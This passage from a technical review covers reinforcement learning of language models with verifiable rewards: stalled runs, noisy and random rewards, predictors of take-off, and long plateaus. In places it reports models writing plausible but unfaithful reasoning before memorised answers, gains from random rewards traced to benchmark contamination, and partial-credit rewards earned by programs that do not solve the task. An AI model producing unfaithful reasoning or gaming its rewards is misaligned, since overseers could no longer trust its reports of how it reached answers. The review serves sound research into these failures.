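Llama mastered the eight problems fastest and gained the least on new ones. Its responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't seem to explain the small gain. The researchers then used a language model to judge whether the reasoning in each correct response supported its answer, a property they call faithfulness, and found that Llama's reasoning often didn't. Llama seems to have memorised the answers and written plausible text before them.

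The starting model also mattered when some of the training labels were wrong. The researchers replaced the correct answers to some problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70 percent of the labels were wrong, whereas Llama got worse results once half of them were. Llama's training reward on mathematics followed almost the same curve whatever the share of wrong labels, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pre-training data, Qwen was no more robust to wrong labels than Llama was on mathematics, so the difference comes from what a model has practised rather than from one family being better in general.

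Rahman and colleagues then tried to give Llama-3.2-3B what it lacked. They first pre-trained some versions further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned every version on solutions to the same 43,500 problems, with either the full reasoning or only the final write-up. Finally, they trained each version with reinforcement learning under three difficult conditions: eight training problems, 70 percent wrong labels, or no labels.

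The model with both further pre-training and fine-tuning on full reasoning did best under all three conditions. Fine-tuning on full reasoning without the further pre-training helped modestly with eight problems and with no labels, but not with wrong labels. Fine-tuning on final write-ups mostly failed, even after the same 52 billion tokens of further pre-training, so the extra pre-training was not enough by itself. The standard instruction-tuned Llama stayed flat or got worse.

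Learning from full reasoning also made the model's responses more faithful, as the researchers had hoped. But it probably raised initial accuracy and taught checking and backtracking too, so the experiment can't show that faithfulness alone caused the improvement. The experiment does show that Llama wasn't limited by its size or architecture.

### When a weak model marks its own work

Without labels, a weak starting model can get worse instead of just stalling. One method samples several responses to a problem and treats the most common answer as correct. If a model gives the right answer in two of eight responses and the same wrong answer in three, the training rewards the wrong one. If every response is wrong, training with correct labels leaves the model unchanged, but majority voting can push it towards a mistake that several responses share.

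Roy and colleagues tested this method and another that rewards the model's confidence in its own response. The table shows their results for MATH-500, in percent.

| Parameters | Before | Correct labels | Majority vote | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 |

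For the three larger models, majority voting worked nearly as well as correct labels. It failed badly for the smallest model because, early in training, many groups of responses contained no correct answer, so the majority answer was wrong. The smallest model did best when it trained only on the two easiest levels of MATH, and it nearly collapsed when the training set included levels 3 and 4.

Rewarding confidence was risky even for stronger models. It improved MATH-500 scores for all but the smallest model, while lowering GSM8K scores at every size. The 3-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score fell from 73 to 27 percent. In longer runs by Rahman and colleagues, confidence rewards eventually led to collapse in every setting they tried, and majority voting helped only models that specialised in mathematics.

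### Why gains on Qwen can mislead

For Qwen models, a large gain after reinforcement learning is often doubtful evidence that the model learned something from its rewards. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

One of the problems that worked well is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The base model could already solve almost all of it. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7 about 58 percent of the time and 12.8, the rounded answer in the dataset, about 6 percent of the time. Each training step used 1,024 rollouts, so about 65 earned a reward from the start. The model soon gave the rewarded answer every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising for well over a thousand steps.

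A single problem can hardly teach a model most of competition mathematics, so the model must already have had much of the skill. Wang and colleagues looked into what the training had changed by altering the reward for the same problem:

| Training on the sail problem | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Reward for 12.8, the dataset's answer | 74.8% |
| Reward for 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
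| Reward for 929725, an answer it never gives | 64.4% |
| No reward, only a bonus for varied output | 63.4% |

With no reward, the model gained 27.4 points, about 70 percent of what it gained with rewards based on the dataset's answers. The researchers suspect that most of this gain came from fixing the format of its responses, because rewarding any answer the checker could read, right or wrong, had a similar effect. Useful rewards added about 10 more points here.

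Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had less to gain from such repairs. Its score rose from 40.8 to 45.8 percent after training on the single problem and to 43.2 percent after training on all 1,209. Training with only the bonus for varied output, and no reward, raised it to 47.8 percent.

Results with random rewards show even more clearly that the starting model matters. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse with random rewards.

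In theory, random rewards should teach a model nothing on average. Since the reward has no connection to the response, the expected update is

E[r − b] · E[∇ log π(y | x)]

and the second factor is always zero. There must be another source for the gain, and researchers disagree about what it is.

One explanation for the gains from random rewards is clipping, a safeguard in GRPO and similar methods. Training often makes several updates from the same rollouts, and clipping ignores pushes that would move a token's probability too far from its starting value, typically by more than 20 percent of that value. Once a rare token has risen past this limit, clipping ignores further upward pushes but still allows downward ones. A token that starts at 90 percent can never rise by a fifth, so it never reaches the limit. Random pushes therefore tend to favour whatever the model already does most. For Qwen2.5-Math,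 this includes reasoning in a style like computer code, which happens to help it with mathematics. However, *Checking the Checkers* cites research that finds this effect too small to explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8 percent. Most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorized answers instead of working them out. This would explain the difference between the two model families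 without any difference in reasoning ability.

Memorised test problems may not be the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards on several checkpoints of OLMo 2, and some changed much more than others even with identical rollouts and rewards. In one test, the training prompts contained random tokens in place of a mathematics problem. The results depended sharply on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the same was true of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Since the model had no real problem to remember, the instruction itself must have brought out some behaviour that the random updates could strengthen. That result is hard to reconcile with earlier reports that only Qwen responds to random rewards, but the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

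These findings don't invalidate the comparisons between models, because Countdown puzzles have little to do with MATH-500 and Zhang and colleagues controlled all the data their models were trained on. But the findings weaken the case for any new training method supported only by higher Qwen scores on older mathematics benchmarks. A fair test would include another model family, problems newer than the model, and a run with random or format-only rewards for comparison.

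A comparison of starting models would also need enough repeats, because some reported gains could be due to chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested models that had been given further reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Only one clearly improved across benchmarks. Another model's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent, which did not hold up. AIME 2024 is particularly unreliable because it has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than 3 percentage points. After training, Zeng and colleagues' Qwen-2.5-Math-7B scored 40.0 percent on it in a single run but averaged 24.0 percent over 32 runs.

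## Can a stall be predicted before training begins?

If developers could tell from the base model alone that a run would stall, they could change the problems or the model before paying for the run. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, whose chest game appeared in the first section, made the most direct attempt to predict this. They computed one number from each base model before training, and it predicted fairly well which runs would learn a rare action.

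### When to give up on the key

The player earns a reward of 1 for getting past obstacles such as the locked chest, each with two tools beside it, and leaving the room within a step limit. The key opens a normal lock 80 percent of the time, and 5 percent of the locks have changed so that only the hammer works. After k failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

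which is 21 percent after one failure and 57 percent after two. If only one more try is possible, the hammer is the better bet once this probability passes 44 percent, which is why a good player switches after two failures.

Two scripted players produced the games for pre-training. One switched as often as the formula suggests, while the other kept using the key until it had failed four times, which is too late to win during reinforcement learning. The researchers controlled how rare the switch was in the corpus by varying the first player's share of the games from 10 percent down to 0.01 percent. A small model with 10.7 million parameters, trained on these games, switched to the hammer about as often as the players in its corpus did.

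### Nearly all the rules or none

The chest rule was one of nine that the researchers tested. They counted a rule as learned if the model's probability of switching at the right moment rose by more than 5 percentage points. They counted a run as taking off if it learned more than half the rules. Of 210 runs, 138 learned no rule, 53 learned all nine and only 19 fell in between.

In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one rule during training, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failures. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that all the rules share one mechanism, which any success strengthens, but they did not look inside the models to check.

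Chance also affected the outcome. When the switch appeared most often in the corpus, 21 of 30 runs succeeded, and the same base model could succeed with one group size and fail with another. When the switch was rarer, failed runs made the hammer even less likely, as the first section described.

### Counting successful groups

The predictor is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches at the right moment and wins. If an attempt at problem i does this with probability qᵢ under the base model, each group has N attempts and each problem appears r times, the expected number is

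D = Σᵢ r · (1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ)

This measure is narrower than the second section's count of mixed groups, which *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) calls effective groups. If the key works in some attempts at a chest and jams in others, the group is mixed, but the model learns nothing from it about the hammer.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted a curve with two constants to 400 runs. It works out to roughly

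P(take-off) = 1 − exp(−0.0032 · D^1.5)

About 10 expected successful groups give a 10 percent chance of take-off, 35 give an even chance and 80 give 90 percent.

If each successful group had a fixed chance of starting the take-off, regardless of the others, the exponent would be 1. The higher exponent of 1.5 suggests that successes build on one another within a run.

### Why larger groups did worse

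A standard run made 102,400 attempts, which the researchers could divide into many small groups or a few large ones. The hammer wins only on changed locks, which make up about 5 percent of problems, so a run with 400 groups of 256 can have at most about 20 groups in which the hammer wins. The step limit lowers this number further. The limit is equally likely to be four, five, six or seven steps, and a player needs at least six to fail twice, switch and leave, so only about half of the changed locks allow a win after two failures.

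| Group size | Groups in the run | Groups on changed locks | Most successful groups possible | Runs that took off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 1,280 | about 640 | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 320 | about 160 | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 80 | about 40 | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 400 | 20 | about 10 | 1 of 10 |

These runs used the corpus in which the switch appeared most often, so a group of 256 on a suitable lock would almost always contain a winning switch. The expected count is therefore close to 10, and the curve gives a 10 percent chance of take-off at that count.

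The model found the hammer about as often with large groups as with small ones, but with large groups, many of the wins fell in the same group. A second win in a group adds little, because the first is enough to push the model towards the hammer. The number of winning attempts is therefore a poor predictor of a stall.

### Repeated problems, bigger budgets and restarts

The number of different problems is also a poor predictor. With groups of 256, all ten runs took off when each of the 400 problems was used eight times instead of once. This meant eight times as many attempts and raised the maximum possible number of successful groups from about 10 to 80. With 1,600 different problems used once each, that maximum was about 40, and 6 of 10 runs took off.

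Repetition also helped when the number of groups stayed the same. Of the 10 runs at each setting, 6 took off when each problem appeared once or four times, 8 when it appeared eight times, and all 10 when it appeared 32 or 64 times. The count predicted about 6 at every setting. The formula uses the base model's success rates, but practice raises them. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had risen sixfold on problems that had appeared eight times.

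The count also explains why a bigger budget let most runs take off in the 1-in-232 case from the first section. The curve predicted 15.1 take-offs in those 20 runs, and there were 15. But the researchers fitted the curve to the same set of runs, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks. If the switch were ten times rarer, the curve implies that a run would need about 40 times the standard budget for an even chance of taking off.

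Restarting from the base model was less effective than spending the same budget on one long run. With one long run per random seed, 9 of 10 seeds took off. Splitting the budget into 2, 4 or 8 fresh starts reduced the number of seeds that took off at least once to 7, 5 and 3. The curve predicts a decline when its exponent is above 1. If one long run has a 90 percent chance of taking off, the predicted chances for the split budgets are about 80, 68 and 55 percent. The observed drop was larger, but with ten seeds the difference could be chance. Continuing a run that had already failed worked in 21 of 30 cases, so when a failed run lowers the hammer's probability, further training can usually restore it.

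The researchers then repeated seven of their tests under twelve variations of the training recipe, for a total of 910 runs including those with the original recipe. The count of successful groups was a better predictor than the other two counts in every setting, but the threshold changed. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer multiplied the number of successful groups needed by two to three. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation multiplied it by about one and a half, even though this division speeds up learning on hard prompts in the one-score policy. One possible reason is that the division also enlarges the updates from the many groups that reward the key. Model size, from 1.3 to 85 million parameters, made no detectable difference.

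### Does the count carry over to larger models?

Nobody has tested the count on a large pre-trained model. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues considered OLMo-3-7B, but it won only 60 percent of ordinary games, mostly because it gave invalid commands, so they could not train it on the game. Their own models used a vocabulary of 108 tokens in an artificial world. The threshold of 35 is specific to that world and training recipe, and a curve fitted to some recipes did not predict the results of others outside their range. A developer would also have to know the right strategy in advance and recognise it in a response, which is much harder when the strategy is a mathematical argument than when it involves a hammer.

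Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) provide some related evidence from a larger model in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model and started reinforcement learning from various points in its pre-training. When they started after 4 billion tokens, one run raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 percent, while another with a different random seed barely improved. The training rewards of the two runs looked nearly identical. By 10 billion tokens, the outcome no longer depended on the seed. So the outcome for a weak model can depend on luck in ordinary mathematics too, although this doesn't show that successful groups are the right thing to count.

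The evidence on group size is mixed. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, groups of 5 and 64 reached similar final accuracy, but the smaller groups needed less compute, especially on hard problems. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *IsoCompute Playbook* that very large groups of 512 lowered the final average reward on hard problems, but fairly large groups increased the number of problems the model solved at least once in four attempts. They argue that larger groups spread the gains more evenly and that updates for one problem can undo progress on another, an effect that the count of successful groups does not measure.

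If any correct answer counts as a success, the expected number of groups with at least one success is the number of groups multiplied by the average pass@k on the training problems, where k is the group size. That may be why pass@k at a large k predicts results better than pass@1. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on different sets of solutions before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models' ranking by pass@64 had correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with their ranking after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for pass@1. But they ran each case at least four times and reported only the best result, so the results don't measure how often a run stalls.

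### Is the token limit long enough?

Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, propose a predictor based on response length. They define the relative budget as

ξ = H / E[T]

where H is the maximum number of tokens in a response and E[T] is the expected number of tokens the base model needs to reach a first correct solution. When ξ is far below 1, successes are rare and learning is very slow. Learning is most efficient when ξ is around 1 or slightly higher. When it is much larger, the model already solves most problems and each update gains less.

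In one version of the theory, a solution needs a fixed number of insights, each of which takes a random number of tokens. If it needs five insights and 800 tokens on average, the chance of finishing in time is

| Token limit | ξ | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.9% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 800 | 1 | 56% |
| 1,200 | 1.5 | 87% |
| 1,600 | 2 | 97% |

Small changes in the limit have large effects below 1. Wachi and colleagues also prove that the number of rollouts sufficient to guarantee progress in one update scales as the success chance raised to the power −3/2. A tenfold drop in that chance therefore multiplies the number by about 32.

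The theory was tested by training two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, under different token limits. Accuracy after training was negligible when ξ was far below 1, rose sharply as ξ approached 1, and levelled off beyond about 1.5.

This is good evidence that a short token limit can cause a stall, as it did in Verma's first attempt at Countdown, but it doesn't cover a model that lacks the right strategy. The theory leaves out problems on which the expected time to a solution is infinite, and for the measurements, Wachi and colleagues estimated that time only from the length of correct responses. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and its correct solutions average 300 tokens. With a limit of 600 tokens, ξ measured this way is 2, even though almost every group of attempts contains no correct solution.

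The theory also assumes that earlier solutions receive a higher reward. Wachi and colleagues leave the case of an ordinary reward of 1 or 0 as an open problem.

The relative budget is still worth checking first, because the check takes little compute and a longer response limit can raise the success rate on every problem. Counting the successful groups can then show whether the run is long enough to benefit from that success rate.

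### Estimating a very low success rate

Both predictors depend on the base model's success rate, which a developer has to estimate by sampling. The sample should use the same prompt, temperature, token limit and checker as the training run.

Suppose a developer samples 10,000 responses, spread over the training problems, before a run of 102,400 attempts in groups of four. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals and, for illustration only, applies the chest game's curve to them. This assumes that successes are sparse enough that two rarely fall in the same group.

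| Successes in the sample | Plausible success rate | Expected successful groups | Chance of take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.037% | 0 to 38 | 0 to 53% |
| 3 | 0.006 to 0.088% | 6 to 90 | 5 to 94% |
| 10 | 0.048 to 0.18% | 49 to 188 | 68 to over 99% |

The chance of take-off can be better than even even when a sample contains no successes. Seeing three successes barely helps the developer decide whether to start the run.

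Sampling more responses improves the estimate of the success rate slowly, because the relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of successes. A run near the threshold would produce on average only about 35 successes in total. To estimate the success rate to within about 17 percent, a developer would therefore have to sample as many responses as the whole run uses.

The average success rate can also mislead when groups are large. Suppose a model averages 1 percent on 1,000 problems and samples one group of 64 attempts for each. If its success rate is 1 percent on every problem, about 474 groups will contain a success. If its rate is 50 percent on 20 problems and zero on the rest, only about 20 groups will contain one.

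In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) estimate the whole spread of success rates. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit the curve to the number of successes on each problem. They also concentrate more of their samples on the hardest problems, because rates near zero largely determine pass@k when k is large. Their predictions were more accurate than earlier methods' predictions. But the shape of the curve near zero is still partly assumed, and a small sample cannot confirm it.

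Plain sampling fails for still rarer events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a sample average of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the probability the model assigned to the hammer at each decision, instead of waiting for the model to choose it. That works for a known command, but not for a strategy that a model could express in countless ways.

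Another option is to split a rare success into more common steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this idea for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, in the simpler setting of undesirable outputs on rare inputs. For a reasoning problem, a developer could pick an intermediate result that a program can check. Suppose the model reaches this result in 1 percent of attempts and completes the solution from there 1 percent of the time. Sampling 10,000 full responses would then produce about one success. With 5,000 attempts at the intermediate result and 5,000 continuations from it, the developer would expect about 50 successes at each stage, and the estimated success rate would have a relative error of roughly 20 percent. The error would be larger if some partial solutions were much easier to continue than others, and the estimate would miss any solution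 that takes a different route.

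## Why does a long plateau sometimes end in a sudden jump?

In some stalled runs, the success rate stays near zero for hundreds of steps and then rises to almost 100 percent in far less time. Researchers often call this grokking, after a pattern in supervised learning in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. The analogy is loose, because in these reinforcement learning runs the success rate on the training problems themselves stays flat and then jumps.

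### A puzzle with 450 flat steps

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example, using DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems the researchers built. Some adapt Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers translated the game into a small programming language of their own, which no model could have seen in pre-training. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add a colour to the end, and choose its next move by the colour it removed. In a family of puzzles called HAS, the program must accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and reject the rest.

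The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 HAS puzzles with three different rewards.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test case, otherwise 0 | Success rate stayed flat |
| Share of test cases passed | Reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs passing every test |
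| Share of test cases passed, then pass/fail | About 450 more steps below 1%, then a rise to nearly 100% |

Partial credit is an imperfect guide because a program can earn it without looking for the pattern. A program that accepts every tape passes every test in which the tape contains the pattern. That may be why partial credit moved the model away from worthless programs but produced almost no complete ones. *Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, says that rewards based on the share of tests passed did not work. The DELTA result is compatible with this, because the model mastered the puzzles only after the switch to pass/fail.

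A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 GPUs, so the plateau lasted more than a day. Anyone watching the reward curve would have had good reason to stop the run before the jump.

### Was the success rate really zero?

Sun and colleagues say the pass/fail run stayed flat because no attempt succeeded, which left nothing to reward. Their test of the starting model cannot establish that there were no successes. If 12,800 attempts produce no success, the average success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 4,300, at 95 percent confidence. Each training step draws 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts. At that rate, one rollout would succeed every five or six steps, or about 80 in 450 steps. The true rate may have been much lower, but it is also possible that some rollouts succeeded, too few to improve the model.

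The plateau after the warm-up is ambiguous too, because ordinary learning from a low success rate also looks flat for a long time and then steep, as the second section showed. In the one-prompt policy with groups of 16, if the success rate took 450 steps to rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, it would take only about 63 more to reach 50 percent. In a family like HAS, where one method solves every puzzle, each success also helps with the other puzzles, which should make the rise even steeper.

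### Other models, other puzzles

Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, showed the same plateau and jump on HAS. Qwen3-4B-Instruct also showed them on REGEX, a related family with more general patterns, and on BouncingSim, which asks for programs that simulate bouncing balls. A jump doesn't need a warm-up with partial credit. On BouncingSim, the model could already solve a few problems, so the researchers used pass/fail rewards from the start. The reward stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to around 70 percent.

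The gain from a jump may not last. The REGEX run collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the puzzles. The published settings also list only one random seed. Luck can matter a lot near the threshold, as we saw in the chest game, so another run on HAS could have taken far fewer or far more than 450 steps.

Sun and colleagues tried to make the jump happen earlier. In one variant, they stored successful programs and added as many as three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to approach 100 percent, probably because the stored programs came from older versions of the policy. In another variant, they also showed the model which tests it had failed and let it continue writing. The jump again came earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often kept its wrong solution despite the feedback.

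A warm-up with partial credit also helped on REGEX, where the model had a small chance of success from the start. After 100 steps of partial credit, the model improved faster and more steadily than with pass/fail rewards alone. On PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed all its tests.

Training on easier puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only with some types of puzzle. The researchers first trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The model learned to master HAS after training on REGEX, which involves matching colour patterns, but its success rate stayed low after training on COMPR, which treats the colours as binary digits and compares the resulting numbers.

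### How short problems open up longer ones

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how easier problems can prepare a model for harder ones, and of why this sometimes takes so long. The model in the paper gets a starting state and a list of L operations to apply one after another, and it earns a reward only if the final state is right. It can already carry out any single operation almost perfectly, but it has to learn to find the next operation in the prompt at each step.

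A transformer finds information with attention, which divides a total weight of 1 among the items in the prompt. At first this model spreads its attention evenly, so each operation gets a share of 1/L. Let d be the number of possible states. If the right operation has a share a of the attention, the correct next state gets a weight of about

d^(C·a)

where the constant C measures how strongly the pre-trained part of the model responds to an operation. Most of the other states have a weight of about 1 each, or about d in total. When L is below C, the states that the listed operations lead to outweigh all these others. When L is well above C, they get lost in the crowd, and the model guesses almost at random.

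Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning succeeds when the length L is at most C. When L is above 2C, the initial gradient shrinks exponentially with L. Supervised fine-tuning still works at much greater lengths because it corrects the model at every step.

During training, let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated wrong one. Apart from lucky guesses, the model solves a problem of length L with probability of about Δᴸ, and the push towards sharper attention is proportional to

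Δᴸ · (1 − Δ)

At Δ = 0.5, a problem with 35 steps gives a training signal about a billion times weaker than one with 5 steps. The model therefore learns almost entirely from the short problem, but this also helps it with the long one, because both use the same attention parameters. The success rate on long problems can stay at chance level while the model gets steadily better at finding the next operation.

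The gradient from short problems fades as the model masters them, because 1 − Δ goes to zero. Training stalls if longer problems have not started to contribute by then. Longer problems list more operations, which dilutes the attention, so their Δ is lower than that of short problems at the same point in training. If the next problems are only slightly longer, they start to contribute while the short problems still provide a useful gradient. If they are much longer, the model must first become almost perfect on the short problems, relying on a gradient that has nearly vanished.

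### How long is the plateau?

Suppose the training set contains several lengths, each R times the one before. Huang and colleagues measure a plateau from the time the model solves 99 percent of problems at one length to the time it solves 1 percent at the next. When R is very large, the plateau lasts about

(Lmax/η) · d^(C − 1)

updates, where Lmax is the greatest possible length and η the step size. For a moderate R, it lasts at most about

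(Lmax/η) · d^(CR/(C + R) − 1)

Both formulas omit constants and logarithms, but their exponents show how much the spacing matters. The table uses C = 6 and d = 100 as an illustration, although the theorems strictly apply only as d becomes very large.

| Each length compared with the one before | Exponent of d | Plateau, in units of Lmax/η |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 | 10 |
| 3 times | 1 | 100 |
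| 6 times | 2 | 10,000 |
| Very many times | 5 | 10 billion |

Once the success rate at the new length L reaches 1 percent, getting to 99 percent takes at most about L of the same units. For a length of 30, that would be about 30 units after a plateau of up to 10 billion, so the rise would look vertical on a plot of the whole run. Closer spacing between lengths means more lengths to get through, but their number grows only logarithmically, so the total time is still much shorter.

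The theory uses exact average gradients, in which an almost perfectly solved problem always contributes a little. With GRPO, such a problem contributes only when one of its groups contains a failure. Removing solved problems from the training set to save computing time would eliminate this contribution.

### From the theory to multiplication

Huang and colleagues first tested these predictions on a small one-layer model with 96 possible states. When trained on problems of a single length, the model mastered 5-step problems but made almost no progress on 15-step or 45-step ones. When trained on a mixture of all three, it progressed from one length to the next with only short plateaus. With a mixture of 5-step and 35-step problems, the success rate on the longer ones stayed near zero through the end of training, so that run confirms the predicted plateau but not the jump that should follow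 it.

They then used GRPO to train two real language models to multiply two N-digit numbers, with groups of eight samples and a reward only for the exact answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90 percent accuracy within 100 steps when it trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers alone. When it trained on five-digit numbers alone, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. Qwen3-4B-Base learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers, and its skill carried over to numbers of three to nine digits.

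For each model, the researchers compared a closely spaced mixture of lengths with a widely spaced one.

| Model | Closely spaced digits | Widely spaced digits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

With close spacing, accuracy at each length rose sharply soon after accuracy at the previous length had improved, and the model learned to solve some of the longest problems. With wide spacing, accuracy at the next length went through a long plateau, and accuracy on the longest problems stayed at zero. The comparison is fairer for the smaller model, because the longest problems in both of its mixtures have nine digits. Nine-digit problems made up a seventh of the closely spaced set and a third of the widely spaced one, so more practice at that length cannot explain the better result with close spacing. For the larger model,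 the greatest length differs between the two mixtures, and 18-digit problems may have been too hard.

These experiments support the idea that the gap between problems matters, but they don't establish how large a gap is too large. The one-layer model could handle a threefold increase in length, whereas going from four to ten digits stalled the 4-billion-parameter model. Schoolbook multiplication of two N-digit numbers takes N² single-digit products, so going from four to ten digits raises the number of products from 16 to 100, more than a sixfold increase.

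Difficulty also depends on more than length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a hard problem may require rare skills that easier problems never use, or come from an unfamiliar context. In DELTA, for example, the two intermediate families, COMPR and REGEX, were about equally difficult, but practising COMPR did not teach the model to find patterns on a tape.

### When learning one thing delays another

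An older theory also predicts a series of plateaus and jumps, but for nearly the opposite reason. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studied reinforcement learning agents that learn several tasks with shared parameters. It found that progress on one task can undo progress on another, which the agent then has to learn later.

In their smallest example, an agent faces two situations and has two actions. One action is right in the first situation and the other in the second. Each situation has a parameter of its own, but a third parameter makes the same action more likely in both, so a success in one situation makes the agent worse in the other. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and v = p(1 − p) for each, the exact policy gradient gives

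dp₁/dt = 2v₁² − v₁v₂

dp₂/dt = 2v₂² − v₁v₂

The positive terms come from the agent's successes in the same situation, and the negative terms come from its successes in the other situation. The success rate p₁ falls whenever v₂ is more than twice v₁.

Suppose the agent starts at p₁ = 5 percent and p₂ = 20 percent. In a step-by-step solution of the equations, p₂ reaches about 90 percent after 10 units of time, while p₁ eventually falls to a minimum of about 0.8 percent. By then p₂ is close to 100 percent and v₂ is small, so the interference has faded and p₁ can recover. p₁ takes more than 100 units in total to reach 50 percent, compared with about 12 without the interference. The average success rate rises quickly to around half, stays there for a long time, and then climbs again.

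Long plateaus require both the interference and the slow learning at low success rates. When Schaul and colleagues gave each situation separate parameters, or trained the agent by supervised learning, the long plateaus largely disappeared. With eight situations, the agent typically learned about three together and then the rest one at a time, and each plateau was much longer than the last. Performance on the remaining situations had more time to decline, and the agent had to learn each new one without disturbing what it had already learned.

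The paper notes that many complex reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus, perhaps because learning one task often helps with another. It also warns that averaging the curves of several runs can hide plateaus, since each run jumps at a different time.

Ray interference and the theory of Huang and colleagues differ on what solved problems do during a plateau. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, the model is still slowly learning from solved problems, so removing them would prolong the plateau. Under ray interference, learning the easy problems delayed learning the hard ones, so leaving the easy ones out from the start would have avoided the delay. The multiplication results suggest that easier problems help rather than interfere, because adding intermediate lengths made rapid improvement on the longer ones begin sooner. However, language models train on much more varied problems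 than those in the multiplication experiments, and some could easily help while others interfere.

### Has anyone measured progress during a plateau?

If a model improves before its success rate rises, it should be possible to observe that improvement directly. The evidence so far mostly shows that such hidden progress can happen, not that it preceded a particular jump.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that better accuracy on single steps can make long problems solvable. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations in four artificial algebra systems, then tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. Of the problems a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6 percent reached a success rate of at least 12.5 percent afterwards, and the average success rate on those was about 60 percent. By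 the same arithmetic as in the fourth section, if accuracy per step rises from 30 to 70 percent, success on five steps rises from 0.24 to 17 percent. A steady improvement in the steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability. But the experiment doesn't show what happens during a run that is getting no reward, because the researchers rewarded the single steps directly and compared step accuracy only before and after training.

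Huang and colleagues recorded a hidden quantity, the share of steps at which their small model put the most attention on the right operation. When they trained on a single short length, this share rose along with the reward. When they trained on a single long length, it levelled off while the reward stayed flat, so the model was not making hidden progress toward a solution. Their theory predicts hidden progress in mixtures of widely spaced lengths, but the main text reports only the reward for mixtures.

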